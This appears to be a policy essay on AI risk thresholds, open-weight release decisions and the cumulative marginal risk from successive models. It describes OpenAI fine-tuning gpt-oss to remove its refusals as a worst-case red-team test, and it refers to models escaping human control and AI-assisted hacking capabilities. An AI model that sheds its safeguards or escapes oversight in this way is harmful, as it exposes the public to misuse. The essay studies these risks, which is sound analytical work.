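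The law is narrower than company frameworks in some respects. California covers assistance to people only where weapons are involved. If a criminal gang directs a model's attack on a power grid and causes deaths, the cyberattack provision does not apply because the model had human supervision, and the provision on escape applies only if the model slips out of control. OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks would cover the model if its help to the gang removed a bottleneck to larger attacks. A million separate frauds worth $5 billion in total might also fall outside the California definition, because a court could find that they were not a single incident. California and New York also exclude falls in share value from property damage.

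SB 53 doesn't require developers to use the state's definition of catastrophic risk when they set thresholds. But it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A developer that had ruled out only net-new harms but announced that its model posed no catastrophic risk would need a court to find that statement reasonable.

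## Deciding whether to release open weights

Company frameworks and state laws mostly suit a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can add a filter later or shut the model down. A developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up both options, and users can remove the model's built-in safeguards.

### Why marginal risk became the central term

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) says that the developer can't see how people use an open model on their own machines, and that licence terms against misuse are hard to enforce because criminals can easily ignore them.

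All of this makes an open release riskier than a closed release of the same model, but it doesn't show by how much. In 2023 critics found that open language models could produce accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Defenders replied that the same information was on the internet. Both were right, so the useful question was what the models added to what was already online. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, describes an earlier policy brief, written by some of the same people, that advised judging open models "relative to (a) closed models or (b) pre-existing technologies".

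Those two comparisons can give different answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of attackers succeed with the internet alone, 9% with a model hosted behind filters, and 12% with the same model downloaded. The downloaded model adds seven percentage points over the internet alone, but only three over the hosted model. If attackers can easily get past the filters, 12% also succeed with the hosted model, and publishing the weights adds nothing. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that closed models are safe without checking how well their safeguards work.

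### Six steps for assessing a release

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open models, adapted from threat analysis in computer security. The table applies the steps to one of their examples, using a model to find software flaws automatically.

| Step | What the assessor does | Answer in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Names the misuse, the attackers and their resources | Lone hackers, small groups or states use a model to search software for flaws |
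| 2. Existing risk | Describes the risk without open models | Attackers need only one flaw while defenders must cover them all, and automated search tools are much older than language models |
| 3. Existing defences | Describes how society copes now | Defenders use several layers of protection, search their own code and pay outsiders who report flaws |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | Compares open models with that situation | No known case of attackers succeeding this way with an open model; closed developers can monitor use but struggle to tell attackers from legitimate testers |
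| 5. Ease of defence | Asks how defences could adapt | Models also help defenders test code and analyse malicious software |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | States what the answer depends on | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and use them, and better models do not dramatically favour attackers |

They concluded that the marginal risk was low, but the same steps led them to the opposite conclusion for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open image models let non-experts make them of a chosen person on an ordinary laptop, and had already caused documented harm.

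Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps to seven published studies of misuse, on subjects from scam emails to biological weapons, and found that six were incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but can't by itself show that open models increase the risk to society. It can't show that the risk is low either. People who cite the finding to defend open release sometimes overlook this. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, though many came from universities.

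A finished assessment wouldn't be enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues say their steps don't compare the risk with the benefits of release, or account for the downsides of withholding a model or for dangers nobody has thought of.

### What researchers have measured since

The best evidence in biology comes from the trials by Hong and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, but neither measured how much uplift publishing a model's weights adds beyond hosting the same model.

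For software flaws, newer evidence weakens two of the answers in the table. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page collecting the research group's work on the subject, reports an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in their code some time before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Skilled people could already study a fix to locate the flaw, so the model changes the cost and the number of people who can do it. But the assumption that defenders stay ahead looks weaker if each fix gives attackers a cheap way to build an attack.

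Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is software built around a model, and an open-source agent can run on a closed model, so this doesn't prove that the attack depended on open weights.

### The NTIA report and the federal position

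The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published a report on open weights on 30 July 2024, as required by President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* considers marginal risks and benefits together. The report compares open models with closed models, other open models and existing technology. NTIA wanted to separate measures aimed at open models from measures aimed at a risk more broadly. For example, if hosted and downloadable models both help forgers, restricting downloads addresses only part of the problem.

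NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring them while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring and advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time". It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and then act if necessary, which could include limiting access to models. NTIA also conceded in its report that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", as quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024).

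The recommendation therefore depended on what a government should do when it doesn't know the answer. Waiting for evidence of harm before imposing restrictions is reasonable for most products. It works less well for open weights, because a later restriction can stop the next release but can't retrieve the model that caused the harm. NTIA acknowledged that its report offered relatively little insight into future models, and the models it considered are now more than two years old.

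The Trump administration has kept open weights unrestricted. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary programme under which companies submit their most advanced models for government review. On 4 August officials told American AI companies that the programme would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) added that this applied "at least for now". Some officials had considered restrictions, and in July The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cited a New York Times report that the White House preferred banning specific Chinese models to a general ban. In mid-October Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that the government had not put those models' developers on the Entity List, its export blacklist.

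Exempting open models is odd if the purpose of a review is to catch dangerous models before release. A developer can fix or withdraw a closed model after launch, so an early review is worth more for an open one. The exemption may exist because Chinese companies, which make the most popular open models, seem unlikely to volunteer for review. The government does test some of their models after publication through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is roughly the monitoring NTIA recommended. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

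### OpenAI's gpt-oss decision

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. Other developers of open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI object that a determined attacker won't use the released version unmodified. They tested the larger model after trying to make it as dangerous as they could.

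OpenAI considered an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could train an existing model further but couldn't build one like it from scratch. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI used its own methods to train its model further. It first trained the model to stop refusing, which almost completely eliminated refusals and reduced the model's abilities only slightly. It then trained the model to do as well as possible on biology and hacking tasks. It kept the strengthened versions private.

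Wallace and colleagues gave more weight to the comparison with existing technology than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company could do little after publishing the weights. They used three open models for comparison (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. The o3 version represented what an attacker could get by tricking a hosted service. The table gives the main biology results.

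| Compared with | How the strengthened gpt-oss did |
|---|---|
| o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests and worse on the others; about equal on SecureBio's tests |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Slightly better on questions about laboratory protocols; about 3 to 5 points better on SecureBio's tests |
| Kimi K2 | About equal on practical knowledge that textbooks leave out |
| All three open models | No clear difference on long written answers; significantly better at troubleshooting experiments |
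| Human experts | Worse at finding errors in protocols |

"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add "a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities" without significantly advancing the frontier. "Net-new" here means new compared with other open models, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework compares a model with the tools of 2021, so the same model could pass one test and fail the other.

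Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't give the other open models the same extra training. This probably led them to underrate those models and made gpt-oss look like a larger addition than it was. The error is conservative, since it makes it harder for a company to show that its model adds little. The tests also didn't measure how much a novice would gain from the model.

OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data, a precaution that users can't simply switch off. Gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a comparable model trained without that reduction. This result was discouraging for anyone who hopes to build safety into the weights.

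The findings "contributed to" the decision to release, along with threat models and other evidence. The strengthened model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below its High level, and it added little to what people could download. The first finding was probably enough by itself, since OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards only at the High level and above. A developer's decision is harder when only one of the two findings supports release.

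| | Adds little to existing open models | Adds a lot to existing open models |
|---|---|---|
| Below High | Release, as with gpt-oss | The framework allows release, but the addition is permanent |
| High or above | The framework requires safeguards, but users can remove them; the developer would have to argue that the danger exists anyway | Strong case for withholding |

The bottom left case is no longer hypothetical for cyberattacks. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well on short hacking tasks as GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had treated as High in February.

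### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as the number of months between the releases of today's best open model and the closed model that performs like it.

| Published | Researchers | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability since January 2026 | 4 months |
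| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking, open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month figure comes from an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI puts the average gap at eight points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

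AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases its range on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack through a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. They also lack active defenders, so they provide little evidence about existing defences, the third of Kapoor's steps.

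The US results don't fully match the others. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 resembled a closed model from December 2025 in general ability and one from February 2026 in hacking, lags of about six and four months. Epoch AI found a longer lag for hacking than for general ability. The two groups use different tests, so a difference of two months in either direction may not mean much. AISI cautioned that its range did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. The longer lag that Epoch AI reported in October may be an early sign that open models haven't matched those jumps.

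Measuring an open model's lag in months also leaves out price. On short tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimated that DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and the older closed model $12.50. At about a forty-fifth of the price, a model may help an attacker a lot even if it is no more capable than last year's.

### What a lag is worth

AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. They can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards.

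Suppose, again with invented numbers, that defenders need six months to prepare for a new hacking ability, and that until then attackers with an unprotected model carry out ten extra attacks a month. If the developer that first reaches the ability publishes its model's weights at once, there are 60 extra attacks. If it keeps the model closed and an open model catches up after four months, there are 20. If the open model takes seven months to catch up, there are none. This assumes that the closed model's safeguards work.

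But if another company will publish an equal model next month whatever the first one does, withholding prevents only ten attacks and deprives everyone of the model's benefits for a month. Both calculations are correct, because withholding achieves a lot if most of the leading developers do it and little if only one does. The lag that developers consider when deciding whether to release therefore depends partly on what they decide.

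Publishing an older closed model adds almost nothing to the risk if people can already download something better at every dangerous task. American companies still mostly don't do this, and Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* attributes this partly to fear of distillation, in which a rival trains its own model to imitate a stronger one. The think tank proposes that companies seeking protection from antitrust law to cooperate on security be required to publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. It admits that the range of models both good enough to compete and safe enough to publish may be narrow.

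### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 is the clearest recent case of a developer hesitating to release open weights. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model, strengthened its controls and gave selected security partners access. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws, but its model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai has since published the weights.

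How much the release added depends heavily on the test. Z.ai's own results are these:

| Model | Finding known flaws (CyberGym) | Writing attacks (ExploitBench) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, open, June | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3, open, July | 80.0% | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3, open, August | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| Fable 5, closed | 83.8% | 78.0% |

GLM-5.3 offered nothing beyond what closed models could already do at writing attacks, but it was 22 points better than Kimi K3, an open model Moonshot AI had released a few weeks earlier. A developer that compares its model only with the best hosted ones would see no reason to delay releasing the weights, while one that compares it with what criminals can already run without supervision would see a large increase.

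Z.ai justified the release as help for defenders, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". It claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offered free scans to open-source maintainers. The argument has some merit. Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models because the safeguards on American models blocked the request.

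The delay itself could achieve much less. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people use or modify the model after publication. Repairs to vulnerable software last, but two weeks is a short time to make them, and users remain exposed until they receive the updates. In the invented example, a two-week delay prevents five attacks.

Criticising GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The article suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated, since British and American government testers found in July that Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome on any of 41 attack-writing tasks, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20 with their safeguards off. That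 is good evidence about Kimi K3 but weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which did far better on Z.ai's run of the same benchmark. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block any of the offensive work.

### The dispute over near matches

People who favour release point out that an open model lets a hospital or bank keep its data in-house, gives researchers a model that its owner can't withdraw, and puts pressure on the prices of the few leading companies. If a similar model is already available, a developer that withholds its own gives up these benefits while determined attackers use the other one. Williams and colleagues' objections to competitor clauses are also weaker when the rival's model is open.

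Opponents reply that a near match is available only because somebody released it. GLM-5.2 became the baseline for Kimi K3, which became the baseline for GLM-5.3. Over about two months, the best open-weight score on the attack-writing benchmark rose from 24% to 54%. Each developer could point to the previous release, and the next will be able to point to GLM-5.3.

They also argue that comparing two models' test scores misses how people use the models. Z.ai's model card showed about 410,000 downloads in a month, 37 compressed versions that need less memory, and three versions that others had trained further. Downloads are a poor count of users, since one person can download a model many times and pass on copies that nobody counts. But each new version can be cheaper to run or better at some task, and an evaluation before release covers only the versions the developer thought to try. After release,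 a small uplift reaches many more people than it did in the test.

The near-match argument seems right for a model that existing open models beat on every dangerous task, and gpt-oss came close to that. It fails for a model that beats every existing open model at the dangerous task itself, even if closed models are better. For cases in between, much depends on whether attackers can already get full help from closed models. If they can, open weights add little except privacy and a lower price. Neither side has measured this well, and both have money at stake. Nvidia, whose chief executive defends open models, sells the chips that run them. OpenAI and Anthropic compete on price with Chinese models, and the New York Times reported that both companies were privately lobbying for limits on those models.

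Developers may also become less able to assume that someone else will publish an equal model anyway. On 16 October China proposed export controls on advanced AI, with thresholds that include 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters or a place among the world's top ten models (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so the rules would cover it only if it met another criterion, such as the ranking. Companies already have to register certain exports in advance, though ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that it isn't yet clear what counts as exporting a model. If the final rules keep the strongest Chinese weights in China, the best open models will improve more slowly, and a developer elsewhere that publishes a stronger one will add much more to what is openly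 available than it could claim to today.

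## Whether small contributions add up to a large harm

Companies apply the net-new and uplift tests to one model, or one harm, at a time. Even if every company applied them honestly, the chance of a catastrophe could keep rising, because additions that are each too small to act on can add up. This can happen over successive models, each slightly more helpful than the last, or across developers, when several companies each add a little in the same year. It can also happen across kinds of harm, when a model worsens dozens of problems that each fall below the severity threshold.

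A company can track growth across its own models by keeping its old results. To track it across developers, someone has to test all their models the same way. Adding up different kinds of harm also requires a common unit.

### Alaga and Chen on pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, ask whether developers measure marginal risk against a world without modern AI or one that already has it. Their example of a pre-AI baseline is a world with 2023 technology. OpenAI's choice of 2021 fits the name better, since GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

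A review of developers' safety policies found that developers are inconsistent about specifying which baseline they use. Someone who reads that a model "adds little" therefore can't tell whether it was compared with a library or with last month's best chatbot.

Their main worry is that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make each model appear "incrementally safe" while the combined risk from AI development becomes unacceptable.

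Alaga and Chen recommend that developers clarify which baseline they use, be more transparent about risk factors, and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it is unacceptably high. A company could state its baseline in one sentence. Preparing to reduce aggregate risk is much harder, because the company would need some idea of what level is unacceptable and a way to lower a total that includes risk from other companies' models. It would also have to start early, because nobody can recall open weights after release.

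*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites Alaga and Chen for a "boiling frog" effect, in which absolute risk rises across the industry without anyone detecting it. The paper also notes that most mature safety-critical industries judge systems against fixed criteria and a stable baseline.

They classify the lack of one in AI as a failure to put agreed ideas into practice, not as a scientific dispute. That seems too optimistic, because developers have not agreed on the idea either. The Frontier Model Forum also did not choose between a fixed and a moving baseline.

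### Twelve releases at ten per cent each

In a hypothetical task, 20 in 1,000 novices succeed without AI. Each new model raises the success rate to 10% above the previous model's, and the company acts when a model raises success to at least 1.5 times the baseline.

| Release | Successes per 1,000 attempts | Compared with the previous model | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.0 | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
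| 4 | 29.3 | 1.1 times | 1.46 times |
| 5 | 32.2 | 1.1 times | 1.61 times |
| 8 | 42.9 | 1.1 times | 2.14 times |
| 12 | 62.8 | 1.1 times | 3.14 times |

Suppose each release makes novices succeed 1.1 times as often as the previous one did. A company that compares each model only with its predecessor never acts, even though by the twelfth release novices succeed 3.1 times as often as they did at the start. If it compared each model with no AI, it would act at the fifth release, when novices succeed 1.61 times as often (1.1⁵).

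More generally, if each release multiplies success by 1 + *g* and the company acts at a multiple *T*, a fixed baseline triggers action at the first release *k* for which

*k* ≥ ln *T* ÷ ln(1 + *g*)

With gains of 10% and a trigger of 1.5, the right-hand side is 4.25, so the company acts at the fifth release. With gains of 5%, it acts at the ninth. A company that uses a moving baseline can miss much larger gains than these. If each model improved on the last by 40%, success would reach 5.4 times its original level after five releases, and the company would still not have acted.

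Small steps are also very hard to measure. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting a rise from 20 to 22 successes per 1,000 would take about 81,000 people in each arm, while detecting a rise from 20 to 62.8 would take about 340. A company that tested each release against its previous model in a trial of realistic size would probably find no significant difference every time, and could truthfully report that. A fixed baseline only partly solves this problem, since detecting the 1.61-fold rise at the fifth release would still take about 2,700 people per arm.

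*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that as more models appear each year, using existing ones as the baseline "could easily lead to an exponential growth in risk". The table shows such growth, but it assumes a constant percentage gain, which may not hold.

If each gain were half the previous one (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the success rate would level off at 1.21 times the original. Neither baseline would trigger action, so using the moving baseline would have done no harm. If each gain were four-fifths of the previous one, the success rate would level off at about 1.63 times the original, and a company with a fixed baseline would act at the ninth release.

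Better defences complicate the comparison. Suppose that suppliers, police and software makers improve enough between releases to cancel each model's 10% gain. Novices with the newest model still succeed 20 times in 1,000, so the absolute risk has not changed. But the defences also work against people without AI, whose success rate falls to 12.4 in 1,000 by the fifth release. A company that gives its control group old tools and today's obstacles therefore still measures a ratio of 1.61 and acts. It seems better to treat this as a real finding, because without the models the defences would have made everyone safer. Some would still call it a false alarm, since nobody is in more danger than before.

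*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk for most harms that AI worsens. It recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because the same percentage rise kills many more people when the cause of death is common than when it is rare. In the invented example, a 10% gain adds two successes per 1,000 at the first release and nearly six at the twelfth. A company that acted when a model added five successes per 1,000 over the previous model would therefore act at the eleventh release, even though its baseline moves with each release. It could still avoid the trigger by releasing smaller improvements more often.

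### Krueger's laboratory and the replies to it

David Scott Krueger, founder of the non-profit Evitable, accepts that thinking about marginal effects is sometimes useful but objects to making marginal risk a standard idea in AI policy. He asks readers to imagine a laboratory that makes viruses more dangerous to study them, with security so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. If its managers then learned that another laboratory was equally careless, nobody would think this made their own conduct acceptable.

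The analogy works well for models that might escape human control, because each laboratory is a separate source of danger. In the analogy, one laboratory has about an 11% chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and two have a combined chance of about 21%. But the second laboratory adds ten percentage points, so it would also fail an honest marginal test. The analogy works less well for misuse, because an attacker who already has one model may gain little from an equally capable one. For misuse, Krueger has to rely on his moral objection that "everyone else is doing it" is no excuse for putting everyone's lives at risk.

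He also argues that, in practice, a company can make any increase look small by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace, and he has seen nobody propose a limit on the rate of increase instead. Increases from different companies also add up. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, it rises by about 10%. At that pace it would more than triple in a year, although no company would have raised it by more than 1% at a time.

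Krueger counts between three and ten leading developers, so one developer's share of the total risk should be between a tenth and a third, and even a tenth of an unacceptable risk of human extinction would still be unacceptable.

One reader replied that people don't justify building advanced AI in this way, but build it because they believe their own contribution improves the odds of a good future. Krueger answered that he was criticising the institutional use of marginal risk, not anyone's personal reasons. The reader's objection still has some force, since Anthropic has made a similar argument for staying at the frontier. If a careful company does make the world safer by taking part, a calculation that counts only the danger from its models omits that benefit.

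Another reader challenged the claim about shares. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first to do so has a 10% chance of having made it safe enough. With one developer the chance of catastrophe is 72%, with two it is 86.4%, and with three it is 89.3%. The third developer adds only 2.9 percentage points, far less than a third of the total.

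Krueger agreed that his estimate had been too simple, but said it was more accurate when the risks were smaller. If each of three developers had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 2.97%, and the third developer would add almost exactly a third of it. He also said that risks from different projects are correlated because the companies use similar technology, which also reduces how much each project adds to the total.

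The reader's figures are a good argument against dividing the total by the number of developers, but they also support Krueger's main complaint. Under a marginal test, the third developer would add 2.9 percentage points in a world with an 89% chance of catastrophe. The reader acknowledged that this calculation ignores the possibility of the developers agreeing to stop. Krueger thought agreement might even be easier when the risks are this extreme, because hardly any company would want to take them alone. Each would then only need to trust the others to hold back, whereas in the usual arms race each gains by going ahead whatever the others do.

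### Parfit's argument

The philosopher Derek Parfit examined the moral side of this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his examples, a thousand torturers each cause their own victim severe pain by turning a switch a thousand times, though no single turn makes a noticeable difference. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once for all thousand victims. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

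Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that the torturers had stopped doing wrong. He argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. This argument also covers two equally capable models, neither of which is necessary for an attack.

Derek Parfit defined the people who together cause a harm as the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. If two strong models each let novices make a weapon and a third is useless for the purpose, only the developers of the two strong models belong to the group. It also matters whether each developer knew what the others were doing, and companies that test one another's models and read one another's reports can hardly claim that they didn't.

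The philosopher Shelly Kagan replied in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that people can usually explain what is wrong in such cases without appealing to sets of acts. In his example, a butcher orders another 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. A shopper who buys one probably changes nothing, but has a one-in-25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so on average the purchase adds one chicken to the butcher's orders. Kagan thinks the torturers' small effects work similarly, because the victim's experience must change at some point, and each turn of the switch might be the one that changes it.

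Kagan's reply works well for successive models. The first release in the invented example adds two successes per 1,000 attempts. If each success killed 100 people, the release would add 200 expected deaths per 1,000 attempts. That is a strong reason for caution even without a theory of collective wrongdoing, so it would be a mistake to treat the small increase as zero.

If a company knows that a rival's equal model will stay available and that attackers can use it just as easily, the company's expected contribution to the harm is zero. Only an argument like Parfit's can then explain why releasing its own model might still be wrong. In practice a company is rarely so certain. If there is a 30% chance that the rival will withdraw its model or repair its safeguards, the company's expected contribution is 30% of what it would be if no rival offered an equal model.

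### What developers can say in reply

Competitor clauses are based on the idea that one company can't lower the total risk when other companies also contribute to it. OpenAI wrote in its clause, as quoted by Williams and colleagues, that a rival without comparable safeguards could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards".

Parfit gives this position some support. He imagines that four people are needed to work a lift that will save 100 trapped miners. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself, in which case a fifth person would take your place. If you credited yourself with a quarter of the rescue, or 25 lives, you would stay, and ten people would die needlessly. What matters is the difference your own choice makes. A company could similarly argue that its safety staff should not spend months on a filter that a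 rival's model has made pointless. The argument is sound if the staff then do something more useful, but a competitor clause doesn't require that.

Developers can also object that a fixed baseline attributes the whole increase to each company. Suppose a different company made each of the twelve releases in the table. Measured against no AI, the twelfth model adds 42.8 successes per 1,000, but it adds only 5.7 to what was available the day before. The twelve companies' figures against no AI would sum to about 230, more than five times the true increase of 42.8.

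As with the two equal models, this objection matters little when companies are only deciding which models need safeguards. It is stronger when the measure is to withhold a model, because the twelfth company would lose its product while the other eleven kept selling theirs.

A company can also understate its own contribution by including models that don't yet exist in the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if each company allows for its competitors' expected models, each may behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will. Such a forecast can help cause the behaviour it predicts.

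### Many harms below the bar

A model might make 60 kinds of fraud, blackmail and petty cybercrime easier, with each kind causing $5 billion in additional losses. The $300 billion total would meet OpenAI's severity criterion, but no single kind would come close. A company might include these crimes if it grouped them as "AI-assisted crime against individuals", but would exclude all 60 if it listed them separately.

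Established risk management has methods for adding up different risks. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the simplest is a weighted sum, and others account for how one risk affects another. Some industries also accept a new risk if they have achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. AI developers mostly decide about each risk separately, and their frameworks usually omit how to judge the total or leave it implicit.

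There are good reasons for this gap. Money lost to fraud, deaths from a weapon, and discrimination against job applicants have no natural common unit, and weighting them requires moral choices. Risks can also overlap, so the same stolen money could be counted twice, as fraud and as a cyberattack. A company that allowed offsets could accept a higher risk of mass poisoning because its model had prevented a lot of credit-card theft, which few people would want.

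Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make a model unacceptable overall. For catastrophic risks it probably should, since a good record on lesser harms does not make up for a catastrophe. For lesser harms, a single total would be too uncertain to justify withholding a model, and it would be one-sided unless someone also added up the small benefits. Banks, police forces and consumer laws already deal with many of these harms. But if a list of excluded harms were published with a rough size for each, readers could see when their total had become large enough to deserve a different decision.

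### Remedies and who could carry them out

Ziosi and colleagues name who should work on each problem but don't propose solutions. For risk that builds up across the industry, they name developers' safety and policy teams, safety researchers, outside evaluators, standards bodies and intergovernmental bodies. For adding up different risks, they name developers, researchers in risk modelling and social effects, specialists in each field, and standards bodies. The table divides responsibility for four remedies in a similar way.

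| Remedy | Who could carry it out | What it could detect or limit |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed baseline reported beside a moving one | Each developer, now; auditors or the EU's AI Office could request it | Growth over successive models |
| A cap on absolute risk | Legislators or a regulator, using methods from standards bodies | Growth from any source that the cap covers |
| Shared monitoring | Government testers such as CAISI and AISI, with developers' cooperation | Growth across developers |
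| Dated reviews of excluded risks | Developers, with an outside auditor to check them | Harms that have grown or become new since the company excluded them |

**Two baselines.** The easiest remedy is to report uplift against both baselines. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate uplift against the fixed one. Analysts first use historical frequencies, case studies and expert review to estimate each step of a scenario as it would go without language models, and then estimate what the models add. The method can't do this for loss of control, because that risk has no baseline without AI.

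A company could report both "3.1 times" and "1.1 times" for the twelfth model in the invented example and still base its decision on the smaller figure. To prevent this, it would have to say in advance that the fixed figure determines the rating and the moving figure only helps predict the effect of one release.

One option is to cap absolute risk, as regulators in other industries do. Ziosi and colleagues cite an American aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. These limits apply to each aircraft or plant, so total risk can still grow as companies build more. An AI cap meant to stop accumulation would have to cover all developers together.

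Suppose attackers make five attempts a year at the task in the table, and each success kills 10,000 people. Expected deaths are 1,000 a year without AI, 1,949 after the seventh release and 2,144 after the eighth. If a regulator capped expected deaths at 2,000 a year, the eighth company could not release its model without better safeguards, even though its percentage increase would be no larger than the seventh's. This first-come rule would encourage companies to rush their releases. Giving each company an equal share of the allowed increase would encourage new companies to enter to claim one, though it might seem fairer.

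The cap would also tighten for reasons unrelated to AI. If the number of attempts doubled, deaths would reach 2,000 before anyone released a model. A cap on the harm that AI adds to a fixed baseline would avoid this. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a partly similar approach, with common limits on misuse expressed as expected harm. It separates the harm that would happen without AI from what AI adds. Its stated aims include comparisons between companies, outside audits and, eventually, enforcement.

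*CENTRY* (2026) similarly defines risk as expected harm over a stated period and gives each component of an AI system a "risk budget", a limit on how much it may contribute. That could help one company control its own system. A regulator would need a similar budget for the whole industry, and it couldn't add up the companies' estimates, because that would count the same attacks twice when two models are equally capable. It would also have to revise the estimates often, since, as *CENTRY* notes, a model's risk can change with its data, computing resources and deployment.

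For now, a numerical cap on rare catastrophes would rest on guesses about how many people try to cause one and how much harm they do. A cap looks more workable for cyberattacks and fraud, where investigators have many past cases to study, than for pandemics or loss of control.

No company sees how people use its competitors' models, or has much reason to track the combined risk. Williams and colleagues think a gradual build-up of risk is especially plausible when no regulator or other body monitors the overall level. CAISI and AISI could do part of this monitoring by running the same tests on every leading model, hosted or open, and publishing the results in one record that they update over time. They already test many models, but companies take part voluntarily, and some results may be too dangerous to publish in detail.

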